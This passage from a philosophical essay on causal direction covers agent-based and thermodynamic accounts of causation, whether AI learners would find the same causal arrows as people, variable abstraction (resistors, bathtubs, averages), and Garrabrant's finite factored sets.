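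Price replies to the question about evolution that "here" and "now" are also missing from an impartial map of the world, yet nobody could find their way around without them. He answers the main objection by arguing that the notion of intervention already contains the agent's viewpoint, and he calls this notion a "Trojan Horse" for those who want causation to be fully objective. When people perform graph surgery, they cut a variable off from earlier influences, but a reversed agent would cut it off from later ones. So anyone who defines causal relations by interventions must first say which kind of intervention they mean.

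Price's most awkward case for Woodward involves a distant region that we can reach only through two wormholes. Clocks sent through one wormhole arrive running in the opposite direction to clocks sent through the other. What we could bring about in that region, and by what means, would then depend on which wormhole we used, and nothing about the region would make one wormhole the right one.

*Pragmatist Realism about Causation* (DeWitt, 2026) defends Woodward's side, arguing that Price's case for perspectivalism rests on an unacceptable premise. DeWitt proposes instead that human concerns explain which relations we pick out as causal, but the relations themselves don't depend on anyone's perspective.

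The dispute matters less for comparing people with machines than it might seem, because both sides can accept that there is a fact about which variable affects which for agents who use the same variables and have the same orientation in time. Price adds a more ordinary way in which agents can differ, using an example of Woodward's. If a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, people don't usually blame a stranger in a distant city, though the patient would have lived if the stranger had brought some. This is because they don't treat the visit as a serious possibility. An AI that treated different things as open to choice might therefore name different causes, but this difference would not reverse the direction of any causal relation.

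### Fernandes on decisions as evidence

Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, keeps the link with deliberation but rejects the conclusion that causal direction depends on a point of view. On her account, A causes B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in "proper deliberation", would be good evidence of B. Deliberation is proper when it meets three conditions:

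- deciding on an option is good evidence that the option will come about;
- the agent's evidence leaves open which option she will decide on;
- her evidence leaves open whether the outcome she wants will happen.

Fernandes's example is Tamsin, who takes her umbrella to stay dry. Her decision is good evidence that she will stay dry, so taking the umbrella is a cause of staying dry. But Tamsin usually takes it when she sees rain, so her decision is normally evidence of rain as well. The definition therefore has to explain why taking the umbrella doesn't cause the rain. If Tamsin has already seen the rain, she cannot properly deliberate about producing it, because she already knows it is raining. If she hasn't looked outside, her decision isn't reliably connected with the weather, so it is no longer evidence of rain.

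Fernandes extends this to the past in general. When a past event is correlated with a decision, the correlation usually runs through something we have access to while deliberating, such as a desire, which already gives us whatever evidence about the past event the decision would. Nothing we have access to while deliberating plays the same role for the decision's later results. This difference arises because we deliberate before we decide, and we do so because we remember past decisions and not future ones. Fernandes traces this difference in memory to the universe's low-entropy beginning, which Albert and Loewer use in their accounts.

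None of this depends on Tamsin's point of view. When her housemate Tod learns of her decision, he also has evidence that she will stay dry. One exception to the account is a predictor who infallibly foresees a decision and arranges the past to match. Fernandes sets such cases aside as unrealistic, and thinks they may involve genuine backward causation. They are more realistic for software, because developers can run a copy of a program on some input and set up a test to suit what the copy does. The original's later decision is then excellent evidence of how they set up the test.

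### Is the thermodynamic gradient enough?

Ismael (2023) argues in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation* that one can find the direction of influence without mentioning agents. The mathematics of interventions allows someone to change a later variable and see what happens to earlier ones. In a world like ours, the earlier ones don't change if one holds fixed the universe's low-entropy beginning and its present large-scale state. Together these settle every past event that has left a large-scale record, so changing something now doesn't affect the probability of those events. No similar condition fixes the future. Ismael considers the asymmetry objective because the low-entropy beginning is a fact about the world, not an assumption people make.

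Ismael compares agents to the turbines in a hydroelectric dam. A turbine's design makes it turn the way the water flows, and it exists because there is a flow to exploit. Likewise, agents gather information and act in the direction the gradient allows, and they evolved because the gradient makes this useful. The asymmetry appears only in large-scale descriptions, and one could define strange sets of microscopic states for which it would reverse. Ismael answers that our senses pick out the large-scale patterns because those patterns carry usable information.

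In *The practical arrow*, a response to a related paper by Ismael, Price agrees that physics explains how we can affect the future. But he denies that it explains why we can't affect the past, because earlier and later events can be evidence of each other. For example, an adult's doughnut craving is evidence of a Berlin childhood, just as the childhood is evidence of the craving. In his view, when we choose to produce a craving, its evidential connection with the past breaks because we deliberate before we act.

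Price seems to be right that something is missing. Suppose the doughnut-eater's school records are in a city archive. If we hold the archive's contents fixed, we learn nothing more about her childhood from her choice of doughnut, as Ismael's argument requires. But the choice is still informative to someone who hasn't read the records. We need a reason to hold the records fixed when judging what the choice could bring about, and the physics alone does not provide one. Fernandes makes a similar complaint about Loewer, whose account also holds the present large-scale state fixed. But the gap is in the explanation, not in what either of them expects agents to find. Price accepts that the match between our orientation and the gradient is no accident.

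### A machine with a causal viewpoint

*Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020) describes the minimum a machine needs to count as a causal agent. The machine must occupy a limited region of space and time and exchange energy with its surroundings. It needs a low-entropy energy source, such as a battery, to keep it from reaching equilibrium with them. It also needs sensors, actuators (parts that change the world, such as motors), a memory that records the activity of both, and a learning component that represents the correlations between the sensor and actuator records.

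Sensors and actuators differ physically because the world does work on a sensor, while an actuator does work on the world. Both processes are irreversible, and so is learning, which gives off heat. Evans and colleagues conclude that the machine must be oriented in the same direction as the local thermodynamic gradient. They also describe how the machine could learn by sending a copy of each action to an emulator, which predicts what the sensor will record. A comparator checks the prediction against the record, and the emulator adjusts until the two match closely enough.

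In Milburn and Shrapnel's example, the machine fires particles at a barrier. Low-energy particles bounce back, while high-energy particles clear the barrier and never return. The actuator record is 1 for a low-energy particle and 0 for a high-energy one. The sensor record is 1 if a particle comes back and 0 if not. At first the machine fires both kinds equally often. The learning component gets a reward whenever a particle returns, so the machine gradually comes to fire low-energy particles almost every time. If 99 percent of the particles it fired were low-energy, the entropy of its actuator record would have fallen from 1 bit per particle to about 0.08. The entropy could never reach zero, because physical sensors and actuators always make some errors.

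An outside observer who cannot read the machine's records sees only a heat source that has begun to emit less energy. Milburn and Shrapnel hold that causal relations appear only from the inside, as relations between the machine's records of what it did and what it sensed. This goes further than the example supports, since an engineer who knew nothing of the records could still block the particles' path and see what changed. The example does show why acting helps. Because the machine began by firing slow and fast particles equally often, regardless of anything else, its early records resemble the results of a randomised experiment. Such a machine also needs to represent very little. Milburn and Shrapnel say it has learned that the barrier exists, but its two records would fit anything that returned slow particles and let fast ones through.

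### What an AI shares with people

Evans and colleagues argue that agents with the same constraints share a causal perspective. If several machines have sensors, actuators and learning components that work identically, and they learn effectively, they should find the same causal relations in the same system even though their individual records differ. This is an argument from a model, not an experimental result, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the machines learn effectively. They say that a very different machine might arrive at a completely different model, but not how different two machines can be before they find different causal relations.

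They name three kinds of constraint, and a trained AI shares them with people to different degrees.

An AI has the same orientation in time as people because it runs on hardware that uses power and gives off heat, it stores traces of past training but not future training, and its outputs affect only what happens later. The likeliest exception is in a virtual environment. Price points out that an agent could act in one whose thermodynamic gradient runs opposite to its own. For example, a programmer could build a simulation in which smoke flows back into chimneys, but an AI acting there would still find that its choices affected only what it saw later.

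AI systems differ most from people, and from each other, in their physical abilities. A program that manages a computer network acts by sending commands and senses by reading logs. A warehouse robot can lift a crate but may be unable to smell that its contents have spoiled. Evans and colleagues hold that such abilities affect which variables an agent picks out. These differences are therefore a reason to expect an AI to use different variables from people, but not a reason to expect it to reverse the causal direction between variables they share.

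An AI trained on human writing starts with descriptions at the level of detail people use, in terms of things such as cups, illnesses and promises. One trained on raw sensor readings starts without these categories, and may benefit from tracking quantities that no one has named.

### A system that only predicts

Many AI systems first learn by predicting recorded data, such as the next frame of a film or the next reading from a weather station. During this training, their outputs do not change the recording. They have something like sensors but no actuators, so by Milburn and Shrapnel's definition they are not causal agents.

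Price describes a similar observer, based on the angels in Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*. Each angel sits on a Berliner's shoulder and tries to predict what that person will do, but it wants nothing and chooses nothing. It could learn that people who walk across a beach leave footprints. Its presence might even unsettle the Berliner and make its predictions wrong. But it would still not be an agent, because it would not choose its predictions for the sake of their results, and Price concludes that it would have no sense of controlling the future.

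Michael Dummett suggested in 1964 that intelligent trees that could watch the world but not act in it could still have a notion of cause, though a thinner one, based on explanation. If they watched a world like ours in reverse, they would see an apple roll along the ground, bounce, and leap up to attach itself to a branch. Nothing beforehand would explain why the apple started rolling when it did. The trees could explain it only by what happened later, so they would notice that explanation has a direction.

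Dummett's trees give good reason to think that a purely predictive system could learn which way events usually run. It is harder to learn by watching which events cause which, but recordings also contain other people's interventions. A film may show someone flicking a switch, and a table may hold the results of a randomised trial. A system could learn from these what happens when people intervene, without intervening itself. But it would have to work out which recorded actions were independent of other causes. In one of Woodward's examples, an experimenter unconsciously lets patients' health influence who gets a drug. A system that learned from those records could mistake the patients' good health for an effect of the drug, and while it only predicts, it cannot check by giving the drug to someone else.

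## Does choosing different variables change the arrows?

Woodward holds that causal relations are objective once we choose the variables, but two learners may choose different ones. The learners may also describe different physical systems or be able to act in different ways. Any of these differences can reverse an arrow, and they tend to be conflated in well-known puzzles about causal direction.

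### The resistor and its power supply

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses one of these puzzles in *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* An engineer connects a 1 kΩ resistor to a supply that holds the voltage at 1 volt, and a current of 1 milliamp flows. The engineer would say that the voltage causes the current. If the engineer instead connects the resistor to a supply that holds the current at 1 milliamp, the voltage across it is again 1 volt, so both readings are the same as before, but the engineer would now say that the current causes the voltage.

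Wentworth's answer is that the circuits differ in what would happen if someone changed them.

| Change | Voltage supply | Current supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 V, 1 mA | 1 V, 1 mA |
| Swap in a 2 kΩ resistor | 1 V, 0.5 mA | 2 V, 1 mA |
| Double the supply's setting | 2 V, 2 mA | 2 V, 2 mA |

Doubling the supply's setting doesn't distinguish the circuits, because voltage and current double in both. Swapping the resistor does distinguish them. With the voltage supply, it changes only the current, as one would expect if voltage causes current, while with the current supply it changes only the voltage. The variables and the available actions are the same in both circuits, so the arrow reverses because the physical system, which includes the supply, is different.

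The same is true of the gas law. Weinberger (2025) points out in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that we can't tell from PV = kT which of pressure, volume and temperature causes which. In a sealed container in a heat bath, volume and temperature determine the pressure. If a movable piston holds the pressure constant instead, pressure and temperature determine the volume.

One objection to Wentworth's essay was that a real current supply usually contains a voltage source that adjusts itself to keep the current steady, so voltage causes current after all. Other readers replied that voltage supplies are idealisations too, and that some pumps deliver a constant flow and others a roughly constant pressure because of how they are built. That seems enough to save the example. Another reader thought it unnatural to draw any arrow between voltage and current in a steady circuit, since the components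 and their connections determine both together. This is a fair way to describe the circuit, but the arrow is still useful because it shows which quantity stays constant when someone changes the resistor.

### Thermostats and other feedback

A harder objection is that someone could readjust the current supply after every change of resistor so that the voltage returned to 1 volt. The person and the supply together would then behave like a voltage supply. Wentworth replies that this requires either a remarkable coincidence or a control system, which measures a quantity and acts to correct it. Wentworth suspects that any set of "what if" questions that flips this arrow must involve a model of the circuit, probably inside a controller, but calls the idea very speculative.

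A thermostat is a controller that measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting on the dial, and adjusts how much fuel the heater burns. In Wentworth's view, a controller makes a system behave, at the level people deal with, as if it had a different causal structure. If someone opens a window in winter and there is no thermostat, the room gets colder and the heater burns as much fuel as before. With a thermostat, the heater burns more fuel and the temperature hardly changes. Installing the thermostat changes the effects of an intervention, so it seems right to say that it changes the arrows, and it does so by changing the physical system. This is a reason to doubt one reader's objection that the structure stays the same and people just ignore most of it.

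Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, use a thermometer to illustrate how causal direction can reverse. The equation "reading = temperature" has no direction until one specifies which quantity is determined from outside the system. Normally that is the temperature, which then determines the reading. But if the thermometer is broken and someone adjusts the heating until the room matches its reading, the reading determines the temperature.

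Feedback can also create arrows that disappear under some interventions. Weinberger's main example is the Watt governor, which regulated steam engines. Two weighted arms spin with the engine, swing outwards as it speeds up, and partly close the steam valve. The governor can't keep the engine's speed quite constant, as textbooks often say it does, because the valve lets in more steam only when the engine slows and the arms drop. Weinberger argues that its more important function is to match the supply of steam to the workload. If a mill owner connects another loom, more steam flows, so the workload causes the steam supply. But if someone forced the engine to run at a fixed speed, the arms would stay where they were and the steam would no longer respond to the looms.

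### The bathtub at two time scales

A bathtub has a simpler kind of feedback, and its causal arrows depend on when you measure it. Water runs in from a tap and out through a drain. Deeper water raises the pressure at the drain, which makes the water leave faster, so the level eventually settles where outflow equals inflow.

Iwasaki (1988) applied the economist Herbert Simon's method for finding causal order in a set of equations. The method is to write an equation for each mechanism, mark the quantities determined outside the system, and see in what order the rest must be solved. Suppose 12 litres a minute flow into the tub and the outflow is 2 × √pressure, with pressure measured in centimetres of water so that it equals the depth. Once the water level is steady, the outflow must also be 12, so the pressure must be 36 and the depth 36 cm. Simon's method therefore gives the order inflow →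 outflow → pressure → depth, whereas most people would say that depth causes pressure and pressure causes outflow.

Iwasaki showed that both orders are correct. If someone doubles the size of the drain, the outflow becomes 4 × √pressure and jumps to 24 litres a minute. The level then falls until the depth is 9 cm and the outflow is 12 litres a minute again. As the surprising order implies, the size of the drain affects the settled depth but not the settled outflow. The familiar order describes what happens while the level is still changing.

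Here the arrows differ because the variables do, although the tub, tap and drain are the same and people can do the same things to them. Weinberger observes that the outflow one minute after someone widens the drain and the outflow ten minutes after are different variables, so the drain can affect one and not the other without contradiction. In an earlier example of the same kind, in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, Weinberger argues that which variables count as external can also depend on the time scale. The depth barely changes over a few seconds, so one can treat it as given, but over an hour the tap and the drain determine it.

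Setting the depth directly causes further trouble. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, describes three physical ways to do it. With the original drain and a target depth of 16 cm, his equations give these results:

| How someone sets the depth | Depth | Pressure | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the tub alone | 36 | 36 | 12 |
| Cuts the tub down to 16 cm and lets it overflow | 16 | 16 | 8 |
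| Disables the drain and reroutes the inflow to the outflow at 16 cm | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Seals a completely full tub 16 cm high | 16 | 36 | 12 |

"Set the depth to 16 cm" is therefore ambiguous, and the usual notation, do(depth = 16), can't distinguish the three procedures. Mooij resolves this by stating which equation the intervention replaces as well as which variable it sets. Cutting the tub down replaces the rule that outflow equals inflow. This change to the tub, rather than a new choice of variables, reverses the whole order, so that depth determines pressure and pressure determines outflow even after the water settles.

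The time scale matters for any system that learns from records. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021) reports running the PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring arrows from independences, on data from simulated bathtubs that had settled. The algorithm returned the settled order. Blom and colleagues say this output has no straightforward causal interpretation because it gives wrong predictions for some interventions. Weinberger defends the settled model because it correctly predicts that adjusting the tap, not the drain, will make a lasting change in the outflow. The model fails only when an intervention, such as fixing the depth, stops the tub from reaching its usual balance.

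That defence works well for an engineer who also knows how the tub behaves before it settles. A system that had seen only settled tubs could not tell which interventions its model gets wrong, and Weinberger accepts that the settled model does not indicate when its predictions will fail.

### Two averages with opposite arrows

An arrow can also reverse when the physical system and the variables both stay the same. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) imagine four quantities, where X1 sets Y1 and Y2 sets X2, and ask whether the average of the Xs causes the average of the Ys.

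For example, suppose the Xs are prices and the Ys are wages in two regions. Firms in region 1 adjust wages to match prices, while firms in region 2 adjust prices to match wages. All four variables start at 100.

| Action | Average price | Average wage |
|---|---|---|
| Raise prices in region 1 by 4 | 102 | 102 |
| Raise wages in region 1 by 4 | 100 | 102 |
| Raise wages in region 2 by 4 | 102 | 102 |
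| Raise prices in region 2 by 4 | 102 | 100 |

An official who can act only in region 1 will find that changing the average price changes the average wage, but not the other way round. An official who can act only in region 2 will find the opposite. Both officials have the same statistics about the same economy and differ only in where they can act. If they looked at the regions separately, they could agree on every arrow.

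"Raise the average price" can describe several different interventions. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes assigning a probability to each detailed way of carrying out an intervention on a summary. If someone who raises the average price by 2 is equally likely to do it in either region, the average wage rises by 1 on average. By the same reasoning, raising the average wage by 2 raises the average price by 1 on average. Each average would then affect the other. A causal graph without loops can't represent this, though Mooij notes that some more general causal models allow loops.

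This limits Woodward's claim, because choosing the variables determines the arrows only if it is clear what intervening on each variable would mean. An AI and a person with different physical abilities could therefore disagree about causal direction even between variables they share, if those variables are averages or other summaries.

### Direction from elementary actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia respond by making direction depend explicitly on actions. The usual definition of an intervention on X is an action that affects other variables only through X, but one needs to know the arrows already to check whether an action qualifies. They start instead from a set of elementary actions, which they treat as single basic changes. X causes Y if every elementary action does one of two things:

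- it changes X but preserves the relation between X and Y;
- it leaves X alone but changes the relation between X and Y.

In the statistical version, the first kind of action changes P(X) but not P(Y|X), and the second kind changes P(Y|X) but not P(X).

In ordinary cases this gives the causal direction people expect. Suppose a child places a ball on a sloping track, and light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. An older child may start the ball higher up, which changes the starting positions but not how speed depends on position. Moving the barriers changes how the measured speed depends on position and leaves the starting positions alone. So position causes speed. Changing the speeds without changing P(position|speed) would require carefully matched changes to both the child's behaviour and the barriers.

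The definition gives stranger results for an urn containing 10 blue balls and 10 red ones. The elementary actions are replacing a ball with one of the other colour, and adding or removing a red ball. Replacing a red ball with a blue one leaves 11 blue and 9 red, which changes the number of blue balls but preserves the relation red = 20 − blue. Adding a red ball instead doesn't change the number of blue balls, but it changes the relation to red = 21 − blue. Under this definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red ones.

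Yet a swap treats the two colours alike. It counts as an intervention on blue only because the other actions add and remove red balls. If they added and removed blue balls instead, the arrow would reverse. Similarly, if there are many colours in a row and each swap exchanges a ball for one of the next colour, allowing additions at the other end of the row reverses every arrow. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that a reader might take this as evidence against their causal interpretation. They also note that if independent coin flips decide which actions happen, LiNGAM, a standard causal discovery method, infers from the ball counts the same arrow that their definition gives. So a system that only observes could learn a causal direction that reflects what other agents were able to do.

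Their vending machine is a more practical example. In each purchase, inserting money causes the machine to release a packet of cigarettes. Now suppose the machine sells 100 packets and takes in 500 euros in a day. Persuading 10 smokers not to buy reduces both totals, to 90 packets and 450 euros. Raising the price by 10 cents, too little to put anyone off, changes only the takings, to 510 euros. On their definition, daily sales cause daily takings, although in each purchase the money comes first. Moving from single events to daily totals changes the variables and the actions that seem natural, even though the machine is the same.

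The definition's weak point is that it doesn't specify which elementary actions to use. The ball track suggests that some actions are simpler than others, but which ones are simple may depend on the agent. For a robot arm, a basic action might be a signal to one motor, while for a person it might be picking up a cup.

### When a summary keeps the arrows

Several researchers have worked out when an average or other summary is safe to use. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) begins with a medical example. Doctors once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and diet trials gave conflicting results. The total combines two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, and by current consensus LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. Two diets could therefore raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the heart.

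To rule out such summaries, they define an exact transformation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. It has two parts. A function τ converts each detailed state into a summary state, and a map ω pairs each allowed detailed intervention i with a summary intervention ω(i). The transformation is exact if, for every allowed i,

τ(P under do(i)) = P under do(ω(i)).

Intervening on the detailed model and then summarising must give the same probabilities as summarising first and then intervening. Every summary intervention must also correspond to at least one detailed intervention. And if a detailed intervention can be extended by setting more variables, the same must be true of its summary.

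They prove that averages pass this test when several Ws affect several Zs linearly, none of the Zs affects a W, and each W has the same total effect on the Zs. For example, one more unit of W1 might add 3 to Z1 and 1 to Z2, while one more unit of W2 adds 4 to Z2. Raising the average W by 1 then raises the average Z by 4, however one divides the increase between W1 and W2. Prices and wages fail the test because a price rise in region 1 affects wages and one in region 2 doesn't. The theorem also assumes that people set all the Ws together, all the Zs together, or both.

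Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that this definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. For example, X1 may determine X2 in one model and be unconnected to it in another. If the only allowed interventions set X1 in the connected model, and set both variables to the same value in the unconnected one, the variables match after every allowed intervention. Each model then counts as an exact transformation of the other, even though only one has an arrow.

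Beckers and Halpern therefore require the translation between states to determine the translation between interventions. Setting X1 alone then cannot stand for setting both variables. Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, also requires each summary variable to be computed from a separate group of detailed variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction and says it is particularly useful for AI models. Constructive abstraction excludes pairs such as the sum and difference of the same two quantities, which can hide the independences that people use to find causes. The average price and average wage are computed from separate groups, but they still don't qualify because the same change in one can have different effects on the other.

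Few real summaries will pass such tests perfectly. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a measure of how far a summary falls short. *Factored space models* (2024), which builds on a framework called finite factored sets, puts detailed and summary variables in one model instead of translating between two separate models.

Summarizing variables over time needs similar care. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf, 2018) studies a process in which X affects Y but Y never affects X. In one such process, each day's X is half the previous day's X plus noise, and each day's Y is the previous day's X plus half the previous day's Y plus noise. In long-run data, Y averages about 0.67 higher on days when X is 1 unit higher. But if someone holds X 1 unit higher permanently, Y settles 2 units higher.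 A single arrow from X to Y can't account for both figures, because the data concern one day's X and the intervention changes X on every day.

The solution is to compare today's Y with a weighted sum of earlier Xs, in which yesterday's X has weight 1 and the weight halves with each earlier day. Holding X 1 unit higher raises this sum by 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and the same equation now fits both the data and the intervention. Janzing and colleagues also show that slow and fast fluctuations can be treated separately over long periods, since changing a fluctuation in X affects only fluctuations of the same frequency in Y. In this example, the causal direction stays the same only if the summaries of X and Y are well matched.

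### Are some variables natural?

These tests can reject a bad summary without identifying a good one, and Rubenstein and colleagues say their paper offers no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. Wentworth's essay suggests one. People choose which "what if" questions to ask, but some groups of questions take far less information to answer than others. If you know each component's electrical properties and how the components connect, you can answer any number of questions about a circuit's voltages and currents. A mixture of questions about voltages, component masses, and the remainder when you divide the number of protons in a wire by 3 would require three unrelated sets of facts. Wentworth calls the group about voltages and currents natural, and argues that natural groups of questions lead to natural variables and possibly to natural arrows.

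If this is right, learners with limited memory have a reason to settle on similar variables whatever their goals, because a compact model that matches the world is useful for many purposes. Wentworth adds that the questions are not purely human inventions, because if someone left the circuit in the woods, animals would sometimes bump the knob and the weather would change the resistance.

Whether a summary is compact depends on the questions it has to answer. In an early version of this idea, Williams (1991) defined the most abstract useful description of a device relative to a set of queries. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) describes a method that compresses a variable while keeping its causal control over something else, so the best compression depends on what one wants to control. Total cholesterol summarizes how much cholesterol a blood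 sample contains, but it is a bad summary for a cardiologist.

Choosing the most compact model doesn't always determine the arrow's direction either. The settled and moment-by-moment models of the bathtub each need only a few equations. An official confined to region 1 can use a single arrow to predict how all of their actions will affect the average price and average wage. An official confined to region 2 can do the same with the arrow reversed.

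The argument from naturalness therefore gives some reason to expect agreement between learners that face similar questions, act in similar ways and observe the world over similar periods. A system that controls a chemical plant from readings taken every millisecond has less in common with people than one trained on their writing, so different variables could be natural for it, but its conclusions need not contradict theirs. For example, someone who has watched a bath drain knows that a wider drain increases the outflow, while a system that has only observed baths after the water level has settled may have learned that it doesn't. These claims conflict only if they refer to the same length of time after the drain is widened.

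## Can order be inferred when no variables are given?

Standard causal inference takes a list of variables as given, and a poorly chosen variable, such as an average or total, can hide or reverse a causal arrow. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, argues that the method assumes much of its answer, because the arrows it infers depend on how someone has already divided the world into variables as well as on the statistics.

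Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, proposes starting with only a set of possible worlds and their probabilities. Every variable that can be defined on those worlds then has the same standing, and which come first must be inferred from the data.

Standard methods may not work on all these variables together, because many of them are functions of one another. Suppose someone rolls two dice, and a friend across the room reports the total but sometimes misreads it. Once you know the total, knowing the individual dice doesn't help you predict the report, and once you know the dice, knowing the total doesn't help either. Any causal graph that implied both independences would also imply that the report is independent of the dice, which is false. *Factored space models* makes this argument about an average and concludes that, when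 some variables are functions of others, generally no graph matches the independences exactly.

### Worlds, variables and factors

Consider a machine that prints two binary digits, so the possible worlds are 00, 01, 10 and 11. In Garrabrant's framework, a variable is a partition of the worlds, which means a way of sorting them into groups so that each world is in exactly one group. Each group is a value of the variable. Three of the possible variables are:

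- X, the first digit, which separates {00, 01} from {10, 11};
- Y, the second digit, which separates {00, 10} from {01, 11};
- Z, whether the digits differ, which separates {00, 11} from {01, 10}.

There are 15 ways to partition four worlds, and nothing in the definition makes X and Y more basic than Z.

A factorisation is a set of variables, called factors, such that choosing one value for each always picks out exactly one world. Every factor must have at least two values. Suppose the worlds are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and let X be the first digit, Y the second digit, and Z whether the digits differ. X and Y form a factorisation, and so do X and Z. For example, if the first digit is 1 and the digits differ, the world must be 10. In the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant describes factors as independent sources of randomness from which everything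 else follows.

Three definitions then give an order:

- The **history** of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value.
- Two variables are **orthogonal** if their histories have no factors in common.
- One variable is **before** another if its history is contained in the other's. It is strictly before if the other's history also contains at least one more factor.

MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk by Garrabrant, illustrates these with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on their own state and those of their eight neighbours. If the factors are the cells' starting states, a cell's history is a block of nine starting cells after one step and 25 after two. The smaller block lies inside the larger, so the cell's state after one step is strictly before its state after two, as expected. Cells that are far enough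 apart are orthogonal.

The order depends on the factorisation. The four worlds of the printing machine have four factorisations:

| Factors | History of X | History of Y | History of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | Y | X and Y |
| X and Z | X | X and Z | Z |
| Y and Z | Y and Z | Y | Z |
| One factor with four values | That factor | That factor | That factor |

X is strictly before Y in the second row, and Y is strictly before X in the third. We have to use the probabilities to determine which row is right.

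### The fundamental theorem

Garrabrant's fundamental theorem connects histories with probabilities. It concerns distributions in which the factors are independent, so that the probability of each world is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. The theorem states that variables A and B are orthogonal given C if and only if, in every such distribution and for all values a, b and c,

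P(a and c) × P(b and c) = P(a and b and c) × P(c).

This equation means that A and B are independent given C.

Orthogonality "given C" requires a wider notion of history, because new information can link separate factors. For example, once you learn that two tossed coins match, you can infer how one landed from the other, so the history of the first coin, given a match, includes both coins. In general, the history of a variable given an event is the smallest set of factors that determines the variable within that event and isn't linked by the event to any other factors.

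One half of the theorem is unsurprising, since variables computed from separate independent sources must be independent. The other half is that two variables that share a factor are dependent under at least some of the distributions. *Factored space models* strengthens this by showing that such variables cannot stay independent throughout even a small range of distributions. This is because the equation above is a polynomial in the factors' probabilities, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere.

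Variables that share a factor can therefore be independent only if the probabilities balance exactly. For example, if two coins are fair, the result of the first is independent of whether the coins match, even though both depend on the first coin. But if the second coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, they are no longer independent, because a match has probability 0.51 when the first coin is heads and 0.49 when it is tails.

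Real data come from a single distribution, so the theorem alone can't establish that two variables are orthogonal. Garrabrant's method assumes that observed independences are not coincidences. This resembles the faithfulness assumption in standard causal inference, but it applies to every variable one can define on the worlds.

### The two-digit example

Suppose the machine prints the four pairs of digits with these probabilities:

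| World | Probability | X (first digit) | Y (second digit) | Z (1 if they differ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.09 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

X is 1 with probability 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, and Z is 1 with probability 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9. Both are 1 only in world 10, which has probability 0.81 = 0.9 × 0.9. The probabilities of the other three combinations also equal the products, at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so X and Z are independent. X and Y are dependent, because Y is 1 with probability 0.18 and both are 1 with probability 0.09, which is less than 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162.

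The order then follows in four steps, which MIRI sets out in a slightly different form:

1. X and Z are independent, so we take them to be orthogonal. Their histories have no factors in common.
2. Anyone who knows Y and Z can work out X. Every factor in X's history must therefore be in Y's history or Z's. None is in Z's, so they are all in Y's.
3. Anyone who knows X and Y can work out Z. By the same reasoning, every factor in Z's history is also in Y's.
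4. Z varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's, so X's history lies strictly inside Y's, and X is strictly before Y.

Someone who considers only X and Y cannot reach this conclusion, because the correlation fits equally well with X causing Y, Y causing X, or a hidden common cause. If they consider only X and Z, they see two independent variables and draw no arrow.

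Someone who thought to name X, Y and Z as variables could find the order with standard methods. X and Z are independent until Y is known and then become dependent, as the burglar and the cat do once the alarm sounds, so both arrows point into Y. Garrabrant's method includes Z even if no one has thought to name it.

The independence of X and Z favours the view that the first digit was printed first. The second digit differs from the first with probability 0.9, whatever the first digit is, so a single source of randomness that flips the first digit 90% of the time would explain the data. The first digit, however, differs from the second with probability about 0.988 when the second is 0, and 0.5 when it is 1. A machine that printed the second digit first would therefore need two separate settings that made X and Z exactly independent by coincidence. This is possible, but the method assumes that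 it doesn't happen.

Garrabrant also works through a case with a third digit, W, which is correlated with both X and Z but independent of each once Y is known. Y doesn't completely determine W. In this case, X is before Y, and Y is before W. The independence of X and W given Y would not reveal a direction on its own.

Garrabrant thinks that the method can also identify natural concepts. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. Someone could instead describe it as "grue", meaning either green and 0 or blue and 1, or as "bleen", meaning either blue and 0 or green and 1. Unless the probabilities are evenly balanced, even someone who grew up with the word "grue" could infer from the independence of colour and digit that colour comes before grueness. The same reasoning could help a learner decide whether to describe something by two quantities or by their sum and difference.

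### Models with hidden structure

The machine might have more parts than its output shows. For example, the first digit could depend on three hidden coins. Garrabrant therefore factorises a larger set of underlying worlds rather than the observed worlds. A model in this framework consists of that larger set, its factors, and a function that maps each underlying world to an observed one. Several underlying worlds can map to the same observed world.

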